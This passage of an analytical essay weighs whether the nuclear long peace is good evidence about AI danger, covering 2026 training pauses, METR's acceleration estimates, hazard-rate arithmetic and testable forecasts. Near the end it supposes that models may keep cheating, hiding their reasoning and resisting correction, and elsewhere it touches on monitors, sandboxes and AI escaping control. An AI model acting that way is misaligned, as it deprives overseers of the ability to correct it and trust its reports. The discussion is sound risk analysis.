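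The comparison works best for the largest projects, which Hendrycks and Khoja note need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Once a model has been trained, the comparison is at its weakest. John Mueller argues that nuclear terrorism hasn't happened because so many steps would have to succeed. Terrorists would need to get hold of closely guarded material, set up a sophisticated workshop and move an untested bomb into place, all without anyone noticing. Someone who steals a trained AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

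Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Nobody knows of a similar minimum number of chips for a dangerous AI system. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A government counting chips could miss an advance of that kind. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

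### The pauses of 2026

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, so their executives are the first people in a position to restrain those systems. In 2026 two companies stopped some of their own work. One of them, OpenAI, paused training for two weeks in the summer, after a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. It paused again in September, announcing the pause within hours of disclosing what its agents had done on government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, include keeping models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research.

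Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. In an announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the company had put off the first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better security for the model and better alignment (getting a model to do what people intend).

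These pauses are the best evidence so far for the sceptics' claim that people will restrain AI as they restrained nuclear weapons. Both companies gave up time in a race worth enormous sums, though no law required it. OpenAI also permanently increased its computing needs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers.

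But each company chose when to stop, when to start again and what counted as safe enough in between. OpenAI wants a structured, evidence-based argument for safety before training continues, like those that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make the arguments as rigorous for AI. Both of OpenAI's pauses also came after something had gone wrong, and learning from failures is risky if one of them could be permanent.

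One company's pause doesn't bind the others. During OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. By September Amodei had changed his tone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the November announcement as the sequel to an essay in which he had called for a slowdown. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An account from Fudan University of one proposal for a pause explains that when a company stops alone, its competitors carry on, and it loses its lead without making the world much safer. Under that proposal, laboratories in several countries would stop together, and only if each could verify that the others had stopped.

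Governments have not gone that far. Condon reports that President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a letter requesting government support for an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require.

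The closest Cold War parallel is the halt in nuclear testing that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1958. No treaty bound them, and the halt ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Two years later the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they could enforce without inspectors because a large explosion in the air is hard to hide. A training run produces no signal that is as easy to recognize, so a treaty on AI would probably need inspectors inside data centres or chips that report their location. The superpowers did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile bases until the late 1980s.

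## A stable danger and a growing one

A long run of years without a catastrophe is better evidence about a danger that stays the same than about one that is growing. The danger from AI could grow even during negotiations for a treaty, which could take years, because the systems would keep improving.

Alexander's essay *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (also on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024) illustrates the point with a story about an experimental drug. A doctor advises her patient not to take 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. He takes it and is fine. She then warns him not to go above 100, but he takes 250 and later 500, and is still fine. He decides that she is a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning that something "will happen eventually" and might happen now has not failed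 just because it didn't happen this time. He thinks people make the patient's mistake when they mock AI safety researchers for worrying about each new, larger generation of models.

The doctor's first three warnings weren't wrong, because she never said those doses would kill him. Morgenthau did say nuclear war was coming, so this defence doesn't apply to him.

The patient's survival is still evidence about the drug. Suppose the doctor starts by thinking that the smallest lethal dose is equally likely to be 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 milligrams, or some larger amount that he will never take. She gives the first dose a 20 percent chance of killing him. Each safe dose rules out one possibility, so her estimate rises to 25 percent for the second dose, 33 percent for the third and 50 percent for the fourth. But the chance she gives that the drug will never kill him also rises, from 20 percent at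 the start to 50 percent just before the fourth dose. The patient is right that the drug looks safer overall, even though the doctor has good reason to fear the next dose more than she feared the first.

A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten essay objected that some of its examples assume what they are meant to prove. Any drug is lethal in a large enough dose, but nobody knows whether AI becomes uncontrollable at some level of ability. The objection is fair, because Alexander's example explains why the safety of weak systems is poor evidence that strong ones will be safe, but gives no evidence that strong ones will be dangerous.

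### Five quiet years

The same thing happens when a hazard rate rises over time. A danger might have a 0.01 percent chance of causing disaster in its first year, and that chance might double every year after. The yearly chances for the first five years are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 percent, which add up to about 0.3 percent. Over the next five years they rise from 0.32 to 5.12 percent, and the chance of disaster during that period is almost 10 percent. The table compares this hypothetical danger with a hypothetical constant one that carries about the same risk over ten years.

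| Hazard rate | Years 1 to 5 | Years 6 to 10 | All ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 0.01%, doubling every year | 0.3% | 9.6% | 9.9% |

By the end of year five, someone facing the constant danger has lived through half of the ten-year risk, while someone facing the growing danger has lived through almost none of it and has learned almost nothing. The chance of five quiet years was 99.7 percent if the danger was real and doubling, and 100 percent if there was no danger. Someone who thought the two equally likely at the start should now put the chance that the danger is real at 49.9 percent.

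Quiet years do count against people who thought a growing danger was already large. If the rate had started at 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the same doubling would have given a 28 percent chance of disaster in the first five years. The doubling also has to stop eventually, since no probability can exceed 100 percent.

### Was the nuclear danger constant?

The nuclear danger changed a great deal. If it had stayed constant and the AI danger were growing, the long peace would be a poor guide to AI. The warhead totals below are rounded from outside estimates, mainly those of the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviet share is uncertain.

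| Year | Warheads worldwide | State of the arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Fewer than 10 | Only the United States has the bomb |
| 1950 | About 300 | The Soviet Union has tested one |
| 1960 | About 20,000 | Hydrogen bombs and the first long-range missiles |
| 1970 | About 38,000 | Hundreds of missiles on submarines |
| 1986 | 65,000 to 70,000 | Many missiles carry several warheads each |
| 2026 | About 12,000 | Nine states have nuclear weapons |

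The power of individual bombs grew quickly at first and then fell. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. As missiles became more accurate, both sides could destroy the same targets with smaller warheads. The total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked around 1960 at roughly 20,000 megatons and had fallen by about three quarters by the mid-1980s.

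Warning times shrank throughout the Cold War. In 1950 a bomber needed many hours to fly from one superpower to the other. Ten years later a missile could make the trip in about thirty minutes, and one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in fifteen or less. The missiles that the United States began deploying in West Germany in late 1983 could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in under ten minutes. An officer in Petrov's position would have had far less time to question a computer warning than a radar operator in 1950 had to question a report of bombers.

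This history partly supports the sceptics. For four decades the weapons grew more numerous and could reach their targets faster, and people still avoided using them. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow also set up a direct line between their leaders, and the United States fitted many of its weapons with locks that only a code could open. A sceptic can reasonably say that people have already survived one growing danger and adapted as it grew.

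How much this helps the sceptic depends on whether more warheads raised the chance of war or only the damage it would do. They certainly raised the damage, and they probably raised the chance somewhat, because more weapons meant more accidents and more people in a position to fire one, like the captain of B-59. But the chance can't have grown in proportion to the number of warheads. That number rose more than two hundredfold between 1950 and 1986, so a yearly risk of 0.1 percent in 1950 would have passed 20 percent by 1986, and getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war would have been almost impossible. The most dangerous crisis came in 1962, when the world had fewer than half as many warheads as at the peak. The forecasters who assessed the war in Ukraine in 2022 thought the yearly risk was about the same as in the Cold War, although the arsenals had shrunk by some 80 percent.

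Some changes, such as missile submarines that the other side could not find, even made war less likely. So the nuclear record is better evidence that people can live with growing potential damage than with a growing chance of disaster.

The chance of an AI catastrophe should depend on how capable AI systems are. Two states with 300 warheads between them could already have started a nuclear war, but an AI system that plans worse than people do can't take control from them. Most of the years without an AI catastrophe are therefore more like the years before 1945, when no one had nuclear weapons, than the years after.

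### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and thought the main cause was AI's help with the research.

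The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also can't check much of the basis for the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

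Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally and computing power grows as before, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If better models speed up research further, and that research produces better models, a naive extrapolation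 gives superintelligence within a year.

The squaring makes her result very sensitive to the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic implies that researchers' work would go about three times as fast, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. That would still be remarkable, but it would make superintelligence within a year look much less likely.

Progress is also easy to see on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People can solve every game. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By September, an OpenAI model had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one adapted to the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor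 reached 100 percent on an adapted setup in November.

Part of that rise came from the setup. The adapted setup lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard setup lets it keep only the notes it chooses to make. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the standard setup. An OpenAI model solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long records. So models already had some of this ability before it showed up in the standard scores. Even so, scores on the standard setup rose very fast, from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months.

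*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measure, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a person would take. That length had been doubling every four months. The models did less well on METR's tests of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for good judgment.

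### Why capability is not danger

A model that solves every puzzle may have no tendency to disobey, no opportunity to escape and no way to keep running once people notice. METR itself treats capability and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, even though METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research.

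Safeguards have improved too. OpenAI has its new monitors, and outside evaluators now see more than before. METR used what it called "unprecedented access" to Anthropic's data to report that the company's public risk report understated how fast progress was accelerating. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies.

The danger depends on how quickly safeguards improve relative to capability. If growing capability doubles the hazard each year in the invented example, but better safeguards remove a third of it each year, the chance of disaster over ten years falls from 9.9 percent without them to 0.5 percent. If safeguards halved the hazard each year, it would not grow. Nobody can measure the improvement in safeguards the way METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete, so nobody knows which of these cases is closest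 to reality.

A commenter on Alexander's essay thought that people could learn as they went along, and that if enough of them had slightly weaker systems and practice in stopping misbehaviour, they might be able to stop a stronger system that turned against them. Another replied that the weaker systems might not be trustworthy either, and that their owners might be fighting one another. The nuclear record supports the first commenter, since people did learn from the Cuban crisis. But they had years between crises to apply the lessons, and if Cotra is right, AI developers may have only months.

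### When "not yet" becomes an excuse

Anyone whose forecast of disaster hasn't come true can say that the danger hasn't yet grown large enough to cause it. John Mueller is partly objecting to this when he complains about forecasters who will call themselves "90 percent right." Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium that Yudkowsky rejects the practice of estimating when dangerous AI will arrive and deliberately gives no dates.

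One answer on Astral Codex Ten describes a forecaster who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks every day equally likely. After 500 days without the event, she should still be 98 percent sure. It would be unfair to mock her for waiting, since she set the deadline in advance. After 990 days, she should be only about 50 percent sure, and if she is as confident as ever, she is ignoring the evidence.

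For AI, the natural limit on a forecast is a level of ability rather than a date. A person who expects disaster once AI can do all the work of the best human researchers has no reason to change her mind while AI can't. If AI reaches that level and remains under control for years, she should become much less confident. If she then moves the danger to a higher level, and moves it again when AI reaches that one, she is no longer making a forecast. People who warn about AI would be more convincing if they said now which level they consider dangerous.

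### Forecasts that can fail

The AI Futures Project has done more than most to make its forecasts testable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. For example, they had expected AI to score 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. Their forecast of OpenAI's annual revenue was closer, at 18 billion dollars compared with an actual figure of about 20 billion.

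After overestimating the speed of AI progress, they then underestimated it. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They moved them again after METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect the first superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without it. They also admit that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such fast progress by November 2026.

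Although the predicted dates keep moving, the forecasts can still be tested, because each version was published with its probabilities. Anyone can score the old versions, which have erred in both directions. Russell and Morgenthau left less evidence for judging their predictions.

The table gives the main AI forecasts that have a deadline or a testable condition.

| Forecast | Deadline or condition | What would count against it |
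|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher is likely | End of 2027, if nobody slows down | Companies still need their human researchers in 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35 to 65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work | Before 2028 | It still can't, which would count moderately against the higher figure |
| Cotra: superintelligence, by naive extrapolation | About November 2027, if the acceleration compounds | Progress stops accelerating |
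| Hubinger: more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Within ten years | People are still here, which would count only slightly against it |
| Hinton: 10 to 20% chance of extinction | Within thirty years | The same |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: almost certain extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence by current methods | Someone builds it that way and people survive |

The higher the probability a forecaster gave, the more a miss should count against them. If AI can't do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, the result will favour a sceptic who gave it a 5 percent chance over someone who gave it 65 percent, by a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If AI can do it, the result will favour the person who gave it 65 percent, by a ratio of 13. The exception for a slowdown also needs to specify how long a delay would have to be to excuse a miss, since Anthropic has already delayed a model by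 six weeks.

The first three forecasts in the table are about progress, so even if all of them come true, AI may still do what people intend. The only direct ways to test the forecasts of extinction are to wait decades or to build the AI that the forecasters fear, so early signs would help. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher share human aims. If they are right, more capable models should keep cheating, hiding their reasoning and resisting correction at least as often as weaker ones. If such behaviour becomes rarer as models improve, including in tests that the models can't recognize as tests, everyone should think AI catastrophe less likely long before 2036.
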